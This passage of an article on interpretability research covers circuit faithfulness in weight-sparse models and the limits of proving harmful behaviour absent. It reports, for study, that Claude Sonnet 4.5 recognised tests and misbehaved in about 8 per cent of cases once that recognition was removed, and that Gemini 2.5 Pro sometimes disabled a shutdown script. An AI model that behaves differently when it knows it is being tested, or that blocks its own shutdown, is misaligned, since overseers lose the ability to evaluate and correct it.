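Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer ordinary model, with small networks that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

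### What followed

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. But the search method also found circuits for a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "she" and "he", took about 10.

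Some circuits also worked differently from the full model. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person named. One model chose the right pronoun 81 per cent of the time even when both people had the same gender. Many of the circuits extracted from it instead chose the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's, which always fails when the genders match. Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training, and suspects that setting components to zero instead of their average made the problem worse.

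In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights can have short labels. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose 100 rules for when the weight matters. A good rule had to account for at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, while cases outside the rule could account for at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to hold on new text.

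| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable label |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Labelling parts one by one therefore works only if researchers choose suitable parts, and single weights are a poor choice in ordinary models. Neurons look better, since most of the important arithmetic neurons matched a rule, although the standard for a match was looser. Even in the sparse models, most weights had no reliable label, and a label gives only the contexts in which a weight matters, not what it does there.

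*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tries to extract sparse circuits from ordinary models, which would avoid the need to train sparse ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a sparse model as a controlled setting for testing interpretability methods.

### Which goals survive the pessimistic view

Researchers can detect a known property inside a model without listing every rule the model uses to compute it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, it found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that researchers found a direction in the activations that represents this recognition and subtracted it, after which the model behaved badly in about 8 per cent of cases. The researchers didn't need to know which rules the model uses to recognise a test.

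Researchers can also locate a cause, though self-repair can hide how much a component matters. If many small rules add up to an answer, the cause may be 200 neurons, none of them decisive. Sometimes researchers don't have to look inside the model. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. This approach will become less useful if models write down less of their reasoning.

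Researchers can predict failures on tasks whose mechanism they have studied, as they did with the long nested lists. This doesn't help with tasks that nobody has examined.

Wide heuristic computation would make it impractical to prove that a behaviour is absent. Even if researchers correctly labelled 99.9 per cent of the 2.1 million rules in the middle estimate, about 2,000 would remain unlabelled, and a harmful behaviour with a rare trigger might need only a few dozen. Researchers could assume that the unlabelled rules do as much damage as possible, as is done in compact proofs, but the resulting guarantee would probably be too weak to use. Removing every known rule behind a behaviour wouldn't prove it absent either, because other rules might also produce it.

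Barez and colleagues recommend full reverse engineering to anyone whose main goal is to guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. They add that its results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings, and that nobody knows whether they will carry over to frontier models.
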